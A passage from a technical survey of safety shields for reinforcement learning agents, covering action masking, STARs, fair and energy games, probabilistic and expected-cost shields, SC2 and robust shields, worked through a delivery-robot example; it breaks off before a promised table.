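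The total variation distance between the old and new policies measures how much masking changes the policy. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities. Masking moves probability p from the forbidden actions to the allowed ones, so the distance is exactly p, which is 0.7 in the example. No distribution over the allowed actions is closer to the original, because reaching any of them requires moving at least p.

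Masking preserves the ratios between the allowed actions, which isn't always desirable. Suppose a policy delivers with probability 0.999, waits with probability 0.0009 and charges with probability 0.0001. If delivering is masked, the robot waits nine times out of ten. But such small probabilities may be left over from exploration during training and need not reflect which action is better when the robot can't deliver. If the policy delivers with probability one, masking that action leaves no probability to rescale. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the STARs*, suggest adding a small probability to every action before masking. A robot whose policy always delivers would then wait or charge with equal probability.

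### What masking does to the reward

Masking barely reduces the delivery robot's reward. The earlier policy, which delivers with probability 0.7 and charges with probability 0.3, earns 1.20 units per step without a shield when one road in ten jams. With a shield and 5 units at the start, its credit drops to 4 about 0.08 times on average over an endless run. Each time, the shield makes the robot charge when it might have delivered, which lowers its expected reward by 0.2 units. The expected total loss is therefore about 0.015 units, and the long-run average per step stays the same.

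Masking can reduce reward far more if the policy's actions depend on one another. Suppose the robot has to load a valuable parcel before it can deliver. Loading uses 1 unit, and a clear road then brings 9 units instead of 5. The robot can also unload the parcel, an action with weight 0. At the dock, the policy loads with probability 0.99 and otherwise charges. Once loaded, it delivers with probability 0.99 and otherwise unloads. Without a shield, it earns about 1.66 units per step.

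With the shield added, suppose the robot starts with 5 units. Loading is safe because the robot can always unload again, but it leaves only 4 units, and delivering takes 5. The shield therefore blocks the delivery and the robot unloads, after which it will almost certainly load again. It usually repeats this until it has no units left, and the shield then makes it charge. With 1 unit in reserve, it loads again. To escape this loop, it must reach 6 units before it runs down to zero, and each attempt succeeds with a probability of about one in ten billion. The average reward is practically zero, although the floor holds throughout.

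The policy fails here because it was trained without a shield and its input doesn't include its credit. A policy trained with the shield could learn to charge to 6 units before loading. If retraining is impossible, the designer should simulate the masked policy before relying on it, because the reward earned without the shield doesn't predict the reward under it.

### Shifting probabilities towards a recurring task

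Masking stops a policy from doing something dangerous but cannot make it do something useful. Anand and colleagues designed their shields, called STARs, for tasks that the agent must repeat forever. The shields start from one of the non-quantitative strategy templates introduced earlier, which can mark a group of actions as recurring. This means that if the agent keeps visiting the states where the group is available, it must keep taking actions from that group.

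At each step, the shield adjusts the policy's probability μ(a) for each action a:

- It sets the probability of a forbidden action to 0.
- For an action allowed only finitely often, it subtracts γ times the number of times the agent has taken it.
- For an action in a recurring group, it adds γ times the number of visits to the group's states since the agent last took an action from the group.

It replaces negative results with zero and rescales. It then removes every action whose probability is at most a small threshold θ and rescales again. The enforcement parameter γ determines how quickly the probabilities shift. An operator can change γ at run time, and could, for example, raise it in an emergency to send a robot to a safe area sooner.

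Suppose half of all roads jam, so deliveries earn only 0.4 units per step and charging earns 1. A learned policy charges with probability 0.9 and delivers with 0.1, but the operator wants regular deliveries. With γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.05, the probability of delivering after n charges in a row is

(0.1 + 0.1n)/(1 + 0.1n).

This is 40% after five charges and 55% after ten. After 170 charges, the probability of charging again has fallen below θ, so the shield removes charging and the robot must deliver. The count then resets to zero. The table shows the long-run effect of different values of γ, assuming the reserve is large enough that the floor doesn't matter.

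| γ | Average charges between deliveries | Deliveries per 100 steps | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shield) | 9.0 | 8.7 | 0.87 |
| 0.01 | 6.1 | 11.6 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 17.8 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 25.3 | 0.62 |

The threshold θ makes the guarantee hold on every run. Without it, charging would become ever less likely but never impossible, so the robot could still charge forever. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, contains the proofs. If each state belongs to at most one recurring group, the agent cannot miss a group's actions more than about (1/θ − 1)/γ times in a row, which is 190 in the example. An action allowed only finitely often disappears after about 1/γ uses.

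STARs enforce tasks but don't keep a running total above a threshold. For the delivery robot, a shield can do both if the credit table forbids deliveries when the robot has fewer than 5 units. The count of missed deliveries keeps rising while the robot charges, and the robot still has to deliver after a bounded number of visits to the dock. In other games the two rules could conflict, for example if every recurring action requires more credit than the agent can ever collect.

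### How much reward the task costs

Anand and colleagues prove that the expected reward of the shielded policy can come within any ε > 0 of the original policy's reward if γ and θ are small enough. For discounted rewards, the task must be achievable from every state, so that no action is forbidden merely because it makes the task impossible. The proof relies on discounting, which makes late rewards small. If no reward exceeds 5, the discount factor is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, the rewards after the first 66 steps total less than half of ε. Over those 66 steps, a sufficiently small γ barely changes the probabilities.

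For average reward, late steps matter as much as early ones, so the theorem also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, which lets it alternate between the task and the rewards. In tasks with several priorities, it must also be able to follow every visit to a bad state with a visit to a more important good state. If the task forced the robot to leave the district with the highest rewards permanently, no choice of γ could recover the lost average reward.

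A related theorem bounds how much the shield interferes with the policy, measured as the long-run average total variation distance between the original and shielded policies. The theorem holds only if the template consists of recurring groups. However small γ is, the shield blocks forbidden actions even when the policy relies on them, as happened to the robot with the valuable parcel.

The theorem on average reward is weaker than it may seem because it assumes that the original policy gives every action a positive probability. If the agent can get from any state to any other, such a policy already performs the task infinitely often with probability one. The robot in the table delivers 8.7 times per 100 steps without a shield. A very small γ therefore limits the waiting time but hardly makes the agent perform the task more often. To get many more deliveries, the operator must accept a lower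 reward.

### Experiments with grids, kitchens and a lunar lander

Anand and colleagues first measured this trade-off with a robot on 383 random grids, each between 5 and 13 cells wide. The original policy maximised average reward, and the added task was to keep visiting a region of the grid. Over 100,000 steps per grid, a larger γ led to more visits and less reward. The robot lost more reward when the region was far from the rewards, because it spent more time travelling.

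They also tried adding a little probability to every action, which makes the robot wander into the region by chance. At a similar average reward, the robot visited the region much more often with their shield than with the added probability. No one has compared their method with the traffic-light shields on these grids, because Avni and colleagues' program is not publicly available.

In a second experiment, two agents cooked soups in a simulated kitchen, and the shield made them keep producing soups that met additional recipe requirements. The game graphs had between 68,000 and 2.2 million states. Computing a shield for the largest took about an hour, but this only has to be done once, before the agents start.

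The third experiment used a simulated lunar lander. The researchers trained it to land safely anywhere, then used the shield to steer it to a helipad at a random position. The shield modeled the lander as moving exactly one cell on a 60 × 60 grid with each engine command, which is very inaccurate.

| Shield | Landed on the helipad | Average steps for a successful landing |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10.5% | 5,868 |
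| safety only | 31% | 8,082 |
| STARs | 87% | 4,650 |

Each figure for successful landings comes from 200 runs, so chance alone cannot explain the differences. The low success rate without a shield is unsurprising, though, because training did not reward the lander for reaching the helipad. The experiment shows that a shield can add a goal to an already trained policy, even with a very rough model. It does not test the proof, which applies only when the game graph matches the real system. The shielded lander failed to reach the helipad in 13% of runs, although the added task required it.

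### Fair games

A designer may know which outcomes are possible without knowing their probabilities. If the environment acts at random and a state recurs forever, then with probability one every possible move out of that state also recurs forever. *Fair Quantitative Games* assumes this property without using probabilities. A player is fair if, whenever it visits a state infinitely often, it takes each marked move out of that state infinitely often.

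Suppose the charger at the dock is broken, but a clear road now takes the robot to a depot where it can charge forever. An unrestricted opponent would jam every road and limit the robot to an average of −1/3. A fair opponent must eventually let the robot through, which guarantees it an average of 1 because the losses along the way don't affect a long-run average.

Fairness doesn't help the robot stay above the floor, though, because the environment can jam enough roads to exhaust the robot's credit before allowing a clear one. Anand and colleagues prove that, in general, making the environment fair never gives the agent any new states from which some finite credit is enough.

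The game with the depot also has no winner. No initial credit guarantees that the robot wins, because the environment could jam more roads than that credit covers. But the environment has no single strategy that defeats the robot at every initial credit. Any fair strategy must eventually allow a clear road if the robot keeps delivering, and a robot that started with enough units would last until then. Energy games with a fair environment are therefore not determined, unlike ordinary energy games.

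Fairness also doesn't specify how often events happen. If every clear road leads back to the dock and the robot can only deliver, a fair environment can make clear roads increasingly rare and still hold the average to −1/3. If jams instead occur at random with probability 0.1, the same robot averages 1.24. A fair model is therefore useful when one lucky event is enough, but of little use for a resource that the agent has to replenish regularly.

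If the agent is fair instead, the game roughly models a learned policy that never stops trying any of its actions. The agent can still choose when to try them, for example by delivering only when it has 5 units. These energy games are determined, and finite memory is enough for the agent.

Anand and colleagues solve fair mean-payoff games by turning them into ordinary ones. For a fair agent, they replace each state with marked moves by a small group of states that offers three possibilities:

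- The agent can pay m²W + m units, where m is the number of states and W the largest weight, and choose any move. This is worthwhile only if it never has to return.
- The environment can pay the agent mW + 1 units and choose one of the marked moves for it.
- If neither pays, the agent chooses its move as usual.

The new game has at most six times as many states. Its larger weights multiply the usual bound on running time by about m², so the method remains pseudo-polynomial.

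### When the floor comes with a task

Almost-sure and sure guarantees coincide for the floor alone, but they can differ when a task is added. Suppose a member of staff has to plug in the robot each time it charges, so the operator wants charging to stop eventually. No strategy can surely achieve this while keeping the credit at or above zero, because if every road jams, the robot has to charge again and again.

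With a jam probability of 0.1, the robot can achieve both almost surely by following the earlier rule of delivering whenever it has at least 5 units. If it starts from 5 units, the probability that it needs at least n charges is qⁿ, or about one in ten thousand for n = 4. With probability one, it therefore charges only finitely often, and its credit never falls below zero. Whether the guarantee is possible now depends on the size of the probabilities, because at a jam probability of 3/4, q equals 1 and the robot has to charge infinitely often.

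This strategy needs infinite memory. A robot with finite memory that keeps its cumulative reward above the floor must charge after some bounded number N of consecutive jams, since otherwise it could repeat a losing cycle forever. But with probability one, N jams in a row will occur infinitely often, so the robot would also charge infinitely often. To stop charging, it must track whether its reserve is large enough to survive such a run, and the reserve can grow without limit. A shield's credit counter tracks this reserve.

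In *Simple Stochastic Games with Almost-Sure Energy-Parity Objectives are in NP and coNP*, Mayr, Schewe and colleagues (2021) study such problems when the agent also faces an opponent. In each state, the agent, the opponent or chance chooses the next move. The agent must, with probability one, keep its credit non-negative and satisfy a parity condition. A designer could model a learned policy with known probabilities as chance, an unpredictable environment as the opponent, and the shield as the game's agent.

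Mayr and colleagues show that an agent that can win can always do so by combining two simpler strategies, which they call Gain and Bailout. Gain achieves the task and keeps the total from falling without limit, but may break the floor if the agent's credit is low. The agent therefore follows Gain while its credit is high and switches to Bailout when its credit gets low. Bailout never breaks the floor. It either lets the credit reach ever higher levels or achieves the task while limiting how much the agent can lose over any stretch of the run. In the robot example, the robot delivers under Gain and charges under Bailout.

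In the example, the opponent can influence how the agent recovers. Under Gain, the credit rises by 1 with probability 2/3 and falls by 1 with probability 1/3, so an agent with n ≥ 2 units ever drops to 2 with probability 1/2^(n − 2). At 2 units, the agent hands the move to the opponent. The opponent can hand the move back without changing the credit, and if this repeats forever, the agent satisfies the task. The opponent can also make the agent visit a bad state and gain 1 unit, after which the agent follows Gain again. The agent visits the bad state more than n times with probability at most 1/2ⁿ, so these visits stop with probability one. The agent therefore wins from 2 units, but not from 0 or 1.

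Deciding whether a given credit is enough is in both NP and coNP, even though infinite memory may be necessary. The same holds for deciding whether a sufficient credit exists and whether a given credit is the smallest that works.

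## Shields that spend a budget of risk or expected cost

A shield with a sure guarantee cannot help an agent that has no completely safe option. Suppose the delivery robot's battery holds only 4 units, any excess is wasted, and one road in ten is jammed. With a battery this small, a jam would take the credit below zero, so a sure shield blocks every delivery. The battery is full again after a clear road, so every delivery carries the same 10% risk.

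Now suppose the robot has three parcels, and the last one contains medicine and must be delivered. No policy can keep the credit at or above zero on every run. Delivering only the medicine carries a 10% risk that the credit falls below zero. Delivering one other parcel first raises the risk to 1 − 0.9² = 19%, and delivering both raises it to 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

The operator has to accept a weaker guarantee, either by limiting the probability that the credit ever goes negative, say to 20%, or by giving each failure a cost and limiting the expected discounted cost.

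### What each guarantee allows on a single run

Suppose a plan has two possible outcomes. Either the robot stays above its floor, or it falls below by a fixed number of units, which is the cost of the run. The operator considers two limits, a failure probability of at most 1% and an expected cost of at most 1 unit. Ignoring discounting, four such plans compare as follows:

| Probability of falling below | Units below the floor | Expected cost | Meets the probability limit? | Meets the cost limit? |
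|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | yes | no |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | no | yes |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | yes | yes |

The probability limit controls how often the robot fails but not how badly. The cost limit allows frequent small failures or rare large ones. Neither limit rules out a loss of 1,000 units on a particular run, as the last plan shows, but the cost limit does restrict how common large losses are. If costs are never negative and average at most 1 unit, at most one run in ten can cost 10 units or more.

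*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives an example with an expected-cost limit of 0.5. The best policy picks one of two actions with equal probability. Its expected cost is exactly 0.5, although some runs cost more. A shield that enforced the limit on every run would have to block the riskier action, and the agent would lose that action's reward.

A limit on expected cost is the same as a limit on the probability of failure if each run costs 1 when it first fails and nothing otherwise, and there is no discounting. Discounting can make the expected cost much smaller than the probability of failure. With a discount factor of 0.995, a failure at step 1,000 adds only 0.0067 to the discounted cost, so a policy that always fails at that step still meets a limit of 0.01.

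### Why a threshold on each action fails

A simple way to limit the probability of failure is to check each action against the safest alternative. A δ-shield, for example, allows an action in a state if

δ × (lowest risk achievable after the action) ≤ (lowest risk achievable from the state),

where δ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that this rule does not bound the overall risk.

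The robot's three parcels show why. Before each of the two optional deliveries, the lowest achievable risk is 0.1, because the robot still has to deliver the medicine. Making the delivery raises it to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The shield allows the delivery if 0.19δ ≤ 0.1, or δ ≤ 0.526. The numbers are the same for both deliveries, so the shield allows both or neither. If it allows both, the total risk is 27.1%, above the limit of 20%. With ten optional parcels before the medicine, the same shield would let the total risk reach 69%.

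Each check assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from then on, and ignores the risk the agent has already taken. Allowing a fixed increase in risk instead of a fixed ratio has the same flaw. The ratio is also a problem when the lowest achievable risk is zero, because the shield then blocks every risky action for any δ above zero.

### Dividing the allowed risk among the next states

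Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem by making the allowed risk part of the state. The agent is in a pair (s, q), where s is the ordinary state and q is the highest probability of failure it may still incur. It starts with q = p, the operator's limit. At each step it chooses a probability x(a) for each action a, and also a new risk level α(s′) for each possible next state s′. The shield requires

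Σₐ x(a) Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) α(s′) ≤ q,

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability of reaching s′ from s by action a. On average, then, the next risk level can't exceed the current one. Each α(s′) must also be at least β(s′), the lowest risk achievable from s′. A state where the agent has already failed has β = 1.

For example, the robot starts with q = 0.2. If it delivers the first parcel, it fails with probability 0.1, and otherwise continues with some risk level α. The condition is

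0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × α ≤ 0.2,

so α can be at most 0.111. Delivering the second parcel as well would need 0.19, while skipping it needs only 0.1. The robot can therefore deliver the second parcel with probability x if

0.19x + 0.1(1 − x) ≤ 0.111,

or x ≤ 12.3%. If it skips the first parcel instead, it keeps its full level of 0.2 and can deliver the second with certainty.

As with the mining robot, random choices let the delivery robot use its whole risk budget. If a failure ends the run, the robot averages 1.8 successful deliveries, including the medicine, when it attempts the first parcel and then attempts the second with probability 12.3%. The best plan without random choices attempts only one optional delivery and averages 1.71.

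The safety proof is by induction on the number of steps. If the agent has not yet failed, its probability of failing within zero steps is 0, which is at most q. The probability of failing within n + 1 steps is the average, over the next states, of the probability of failing within n steps. By the induction hypothesis, each of those probabilities is at most the risk level of its state, and the average risk level is at most q. The probability of ever failing is therefore at most q. This holds for every policy that obeys the shield, including an untrained neural network.

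Safety during training therefore means only that each policy the agent uses has a risk of at most p. With p = 0.05, a thousand training runs could still include about 50 failures.

### When the shielded agent can still be optimal

The optimality theorem has three parts. The first is that the shielded model always has an optimal policy that assigns each pair (s, q) one fixed set of action probabilities and risk levels. The robot can still choose randomly between delivering and waiting according to those probabilities, but an optimal policy never needs to mix more than two actions.

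Second, if the shield uses the exact values of β, this policy has the highest expected discounted reward of all policies whose probability of failure is at most p, including policies that depend on the entire past.

The third part concerns approximate values. As with credits, stopping value iteration early gives estimates that are too low to be safe. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use interval iteration, which also computes upper bounds. As the upper bounds approach β, the reward of the best shielded policy approaches the optimum, provided some policy has a risk strictly below p. If no policy could bring the robot's risk below 10% and the operator set the limit at exactly 10%, even a tiny overestimate would leave the shield with no policy to allow.

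The method requires known transition probabilities, at least for the part of the model that affects safety, but it does not require the rewards in advance. In a Pac-Man game, for example, the shield's model can leave out the coins and include only the player and the ghost, though it still has more than 100,000 states.

In the experiments, agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) in six environments, with risk limits between 0.1% and 5%. In one environment, the agent has to keep a video buffer from running empty and can refill it quickly or slowly. The probability that it uses the quick method more than 20 times in 40 steps must be at most 0.001. To express this limit on a running total as a risk limit, the state includes a count of quick refills, and every state with a count above 20 is unsafe.

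The shielded agents stayed within their limits in all six environments, during and after training. They earned more reward than agents trained with PPO-Lagrangian, which penalises violations, or with CPO, which restricts each change to the policy. The very strict limits may have put those methods at a disadvantage. With a limit of 50%, CPO found roughly the best policy in two of the simpler environments, though much more slowly.

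### Shields that track an agent's past risks

A probabilistic shield needs the agent to specify how it will divide its risk. A finished policy usually specifies only its next action, and Heck and colleagues prove that this makes a perfect shield impossible. For every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model in which no shield both keeps the risk within the limit and leaves every safe policy unchanged.

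Suppose the robot is equally likely to be sent north or south. Each district has a bad road that always exhausts its battery and a safe road that never does. If the probability of exhausting the battery may not exceed 50%, a policy may take the bad road in one district but not in both. When the robot proposes the bad road in the north, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the south. Blocking the road may therefore interfere with a safe policy, but if the shield allows the bad road in both districts, a policy that takes it in both will always exhaust the battery.

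Probabilistic shielding avoids this problem because the robot must assign a risk level to each direction before its direction is determined. It can assign 1 to the north and 0 to the south, or the reverse, since both assignments average 0.5.

For agents that make no such commitment, Heck and colleagues propose two shields that make different assumptions about the paths a run did not take. The optimistic shield assumes the agent would have been as safe as possible on those paths. At each step, it multiplies the extra risk of the agent's choice by the probability of the history so far and adds the result to a running total. It allows the choice if the total stays within the limit minus the lowest achievable risk.

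For the robot, this leaves 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first optional delivery uses 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09. The second would use another 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, so the shield blocks it. The shield works here, but in the example with two districts it would allow both bad roads, because each adds only 0.5 to its own run.

The pessimistic shield assumes the riskiest behaviour on all other paths and keeps the overall risk within the limit. It allows the agent to take risks only after the agent has been cautious. The robot may deliver the second parcel only if it has skipped the first. In the two districts, it may never take a bad road.

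Saturated shields lie between these extremes. They are safe, but allowing any further policy would exceed the limit. In the two districts, one saturated shield allows only the northern bad road and another allows only the southern one. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but their proof doesn't show how to compute one.

A practical method builds the shield from records of the agent's proposed actions. The shield at first permits only the safest actions. The method then considers the recorded choices one at a time, each with the history that led to it, and adds a choice only if the worst policy the shield would then permit stays within the limit. The order of the records affects the result, because adding a risky choice with no benefit can prevent a useful one from being added later. As the agent supplies more records, the shield approaches a saturated one.

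A designer can also build such a shield while the agent is operating, but must update it only between runs. If the shield changed during a run, it could allow the bad road on a northern run because the south was still safe, and on a southern run because the north was still safe.

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on a corridor with a pit, a power-management problem and two drone-delivery tasks. The table shows their results for an agent that ignored safety, with a risk limit of 20%. Each entry gives the risk of failure and the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

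| Model | Risk without a shield | Safest actions only | Fixed extra risk per action | Built during use | Built from records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 12.5%, 74% | 12.5%, 94% | 12.5%, 97% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 6.2%, 87% | 9.7%, 91% |
| Small drone task | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% | 20.0%, 66% |
| Large drone task | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% | 20.0%, 74% |

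The shield with a fixed threshold per action exceeded the limit on two of the four models. On the large drone task, it stayed within the limit and allowed more actions than the history-dependent shields, but nothing guaranteed this in advance.

History-dependent shields learn slowly if the agent rarely repeats itself. When the agent acted at random on the small drone task, the shield built from records still allowed only the safest actions. In most cases, though, 40,000 recorded steps brought the share of allowed actions close to its final value. The shields needed less than 500 megabytes of memory and could check at least 700 actions per second.

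### A budget of expected cost without a model

ProSh sets a budget for expected discounted cost and does not require known transition probabilities. Instead, it uses a critic, a neural network trained on the agent's experience, to estimate the lowest expected discounted cost that the agent can achieve after taking a given action in a given state.

At each step, the policy proposes a probability and a budget for each action. Each action's budget must be at least the critic's estimate for that action. If the average budget, after discounting, exceeds the agent's current budget, the shield mixes in the safest action, which is the one with the critic's lowest estimate. For example, suppose the policy's proposal needs 12 units after discounting, the safest action needs 4, and the agent has 10. The shield then follows the proposal with probability 3/4 and takes the safest action with probability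 1/4, since ¾ × 12 + ¼ × 4 = 10. If even the safest action needs more than the current budget, the shield takes it anyway.

After the move, the new budget is the critic's cost estimate for the next state plus any surplus from the action. Suppose an action has a budget of 12 and an estimated cost of 8, which leaves a surplus of 4. If the estimate for the next state is 5, the new budget is 9. If a worse outcome leads to a state with an estimate of 11, the new budget is 15. The agent therefore gets a larger budget after a worse outcome, which is why a single run can cost more than the original budget.

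For every policy that obeys the shield, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove the bound

expected discounted cost ≤ x₀/γ + 2Δ/(1 − γ),

provided the critic's estimate for the starting state is at most x₀. Here x₀ is the starting budget and γ is the discount factor for costs. The division by γ is necessary because the budget counts all costs as if they came one step later. The statement in the main text omits it, but the proof in the appendix gives this form. Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions.

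The second term is the amount by which errors can push the cost above the budget. Each budget update uses two of the critic's estimates, one for the action and one for the next state, and each estimate can be wrong by Δ. The discounted sum of these errors is 2Δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2Δ/(1 − γ).

The experiments used γ = 0.995, so this term is 400 times the critic's error. With a budget of 10, an error of 0.01 raises the bound from about 10 to 14, and an error of 0.1 raises it to 50. Each step costs at most 1, so no run can have a discounted cost above 200, and the bound guarantees nothing once the error reaches about 0.475.

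A designer who knew the error could compensate by starting with a smaller budget. With an error of 0.01 and a limit of 10, a starting budget of 5.97 would be enough. But Δ compares the critic with the true lowest costs, which nobody knows without a model, and it includes states the agent has hardly ever visited. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues cite results showing that the error tends to zero under certain conditions, such as when a table replaces the neural network and the agent explores enough. The guarantee is therefore weakest early in training, when the critic has been trained on little data.

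Exploration weakens the guarantee further. If the agent replaces one action in a thousand with an arbitrary one, the bound in the corresponding theorem increases by up to 33. This is the worst case, and the actual increase may be much smaller.

ProSh's optimality theorem covers only deterministic environments, where each action has one possible outcome. When outcomes are random, the critic's estimates fix how the budget is divided among them. Unlike in probabilistic shielding, the agent can't save its surplus for the outcome where it would earn the most reward. The paper suggests learning this division as future work.

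### ProSh in simulation

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh on six simulated robot tasks, with three training runs for each. Two robots had to run or hop without going too fast. In the other tasks, a simple robot or a car had to circle without leaving an area or reach a goal without touching hazards. Each step in violation added 1 to the cost, and the cost limit was 10, or 5 for the two goal tasks.

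| Task | ProSh's cost | ProSh's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Running | always below the limit | higher than CPO, FOCOPS and PPO-Saute |
| Hopping | always below the limit | lower than PPO-Saute, which was also safe |
| Circling (both robots) | below the limit after the first few steps | higher than PPO-Saute, the only other safe method |
| Reaching a goal (simple robot) | below the limit on average, but still rated unsafe | lower than CPO and FOCOPS, which were less safe |
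| Reaching a goal (car) | above the limit only when the variation between runs is included | slightly lower than CPO and FOCOPS, which were less safe |

ProSh was considerably safer than most of its competitors, but on the circling tasks it did not always stay within the limit from the start. PPO-Saute was the only method that was safe on both goal tasks, though it earned very little reward there. PPO-Saute tracks the remaining cost budget of each run and is designed to keep almost every run within it. This is stricter than limiting the average cost, which may explain part of the difference in reward.

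### From a single limit to nested ones

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, in *SC2*, a paper from a 2026 conference on knowledge representation, distinguish three common kinds of constraint:

- **Expected cumulative cost:** the expected discounted sum of all costs must stay below a limit, as in ProSh.
- **Avoidance:** the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state must stay below a limit, as in probabilistic shielding.
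- **Multi-objective avoidance:** several avoidance constraints must hold at once. For example, the robot might have to keep its battery from running out with probability 99% and avoid collisions with probability 99.9%.

Only the first applies directly to a cumulative sum. To protect a running total with the other two, a designer has to include the total in the state, as in the video-buffer example. The other two then limit how often the total crosses the floor, which an expected-cost budget does not do.

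The paper's own method, SC2, handles a broader class of constraints, in which one probability requirement can contain another. In its experiments, the agent had to have at least a 0.9 probability (0.5 in an easier version) of keeping its chance of staying safe forever at 0.6 or higher at every step.

The nested condition is stricter than an ordinary limit on risk. Suppose a robot takes a bad road in 20% of runs and fails on half of those. Its overall risk is 10%, which meets an ordinary limit of 10%. But once it takes the bad road, its chance of staying safe is only 50%, so the nested condition holds in only 80% of runs, short of the required 90%. An operator could use such a condition to limit how often a person has to take over from the robot.

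SC2 extends each state with a promised probability for every part of the requirement. For example, if the agent promises to stay safe with probability 0.8, the promises it makes for the next states must average at least 0.8. The solver first computes which combinations of promises the agent can keep from each state. If a neural network proposes a combination that breaks these rules, the shield mixes it with a known safe choice until the result is allowed.

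Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy SC2 uses in training satisfies the constraint and that the best shielded policy earns as much expected discounted reward as any policy that satisfies it. Both results assume an exact model. They tested SC2 on the video buffer, on a grid with bombs, and on two sizes of Pac-Man, the larger with more than 100,000 states. They measured only reward and did not compare SC2 with other methods, including those with weaker guarantees.

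## What errors in the model do to the guarantee

SC2's guarantees assume an exact model, and so do the proofs behind most of the shields described so far. For the delivery robot's floor, three things have to be true:

- The graph contains every move the environment can make.
- No real weight is lower than the weight in the model.
- The shield never overestimates the robot's credit.

If the model is too pessimistic, the cumulative reward still stays above the threshold, but the shield blocks some safe deliveries. This can happen when the model allows for jams on a road that never jams, or underestimates the charge in the battery.

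### Errors in the weights

If each real weight can differ from the model by up to d units, the real total after k steps may be up to kd below the model's total. With d = 0.5, a robot that charges ten times may hold only 5 units while its counter shows 10. The original table also becomes unsafe immediately, because a robot that sets out with exactly 5 units and meets a jam may lose 2.5 and then 3.5 units, ending at −1.

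In a discounted sum the error stays bounded, because discounting shrinks late errors along with late rewards. The total error is at most

d + λd + λ²d + … = d/(1 − λ).

With d = 0.5 and λ = 0.9, this is 5 units. A designer who wants a real discounted sum of at least 5 would therefore set the shield's floor to 10, and the robot can guarantee 10 only by charging forever.

If each weight is off by at most d, the designer can cover the error in a mission of known length N with an extra reserve of Nd. For example, a mission of 1,000 steps with d = 0.01 needs 10 more units. No finite reserve is enough for an endless run, so the designer has to lower every weight by d and solve the game again. Each real weight is then at least as high as the lowered weight, so the earlier proof still applies.

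A delivery through a jam now takes 2 + d units and then 3 + d, so the robot needs a credit of 5 + 2d. The credit needed rises from 5 to 6 when d = 0.5, and to 7 when d = 1, at which point charging has weight 0 in the lowered game. If d is greater than 1, charging and jammed deliveries both lose credit, and the robot has no winning strategy. In general, the repair works exactly when d is no larger than the average the agent could guarantee in the original game (1 for the robot), because a finite credit suffices only if the lowered average is at least zero.

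A designer who knows more about the errors may not need to lower every weight. If the charger's output is exact and only the energy used in driving varies, the designer needs to lower only the weights on the road. Charging still gains 1 unit, and the robot can win however large d is.

### Errors in the measured credit

The shield's counter has to use the lowered weights too, or it will drift above the real credit. Using them makes the counter pessimistic. With d = 0.5, a robot that sets out with 6 units and meets a jam returns with 3.5 on the counter, and it needs five charges before it may deliver again. If the real weights match the original model, the robot has 5 units left, and with a battery gauge it would need only one charge.

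A gauge's errors don't accumulate, because each reading is a new measurement. Subtracting the largest possible error from a reading gives a lower bound on the real credit. The lowered counter is also a lower bound, so the shield can use whichever is higher.

The shield must always allow a move with the smallest need, even if the corrected reading is below that need. Otherwise, the shield could block every action, including charging, when a robot's battery is nearly empty. This exception is safe because the real credit is provably never below the least sufficient credit of the current state.

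Lowering the weights isn't enough if the store has a strict upper limit, because a larger gain than expected can make it overflow. *Optimal and Robust Controller Synthesis* (2018) deals with this case for systems with clocks. Its model allows for imprecision in every rate of energy flow and every sudden change in energy. A single schedule of delays can then lead to many energy levels, and the controller has to plan for all of them.

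### Missing moves and wrong probabilities

Suppose a jam can also force the robot to take a detour back to the dock, which uses another 3 units, and the model omits this detour. The shield allows a delivery at 5 units, and the credit can then fall from 5 to 3 to 0, and to −3 after the detour. If the model included the detour, the shield would require 8 units before allowing a delivery.

As with jams, the table doesn't depend on how likely the detour is. Wrong probabilities therefore cannot invalidate a hard floor unless the model assigns probability zero to something that can happen.

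Data alone cannot establish that a move has zero probability. If the robot has made 1,000 deliveries without a detour, the standard 95% confidence interval for the probability of a detour still extends to 0.37%. For a sure guarantee, the list of possible moves has to come from another source, such as the design of the system or a map of the district.

A probabilistic guarantee depends on the possible moves and their probabilities. In the previous section, the robot had a risk limit of 20% and could deliver one optional parcel before the medicine, at a total risk of 19%. This risk is based on 10% of roads jamming. If 11% jam, the risk is 1 − 0.89² = 20.8%, which is above the limit.

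### A shield for every probability the data allow

A designer with limited data can replace each estimated probability with a range. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build shields for robust MDPs, in which every action in every state has a set of possible probability distributions over the next states. They treat this as a game in which the agent chooses its actions and an adversary chooses a distribution from the set at each step. The adversary's choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. Real probabilities usually stay fixed, so the adversary is stronger than any real environment.

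The shield uses a risk budget, like the probabilistic shields of the previous section, but it averages the budget over the next states with the distribution that makes this average largest.

To get the ranges, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sample each action many times and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains the true probability with a chosen confidence. Suppose the robot's records show that one road in ten jammed. If u is the upper end of the interval, the risk is at most u when the robot delivers only the medicine and at most 1 − (1 − u)² when it delivers one optional parcel first. The table shows how often the robot may attempt the parcel under a 20% risk limit.

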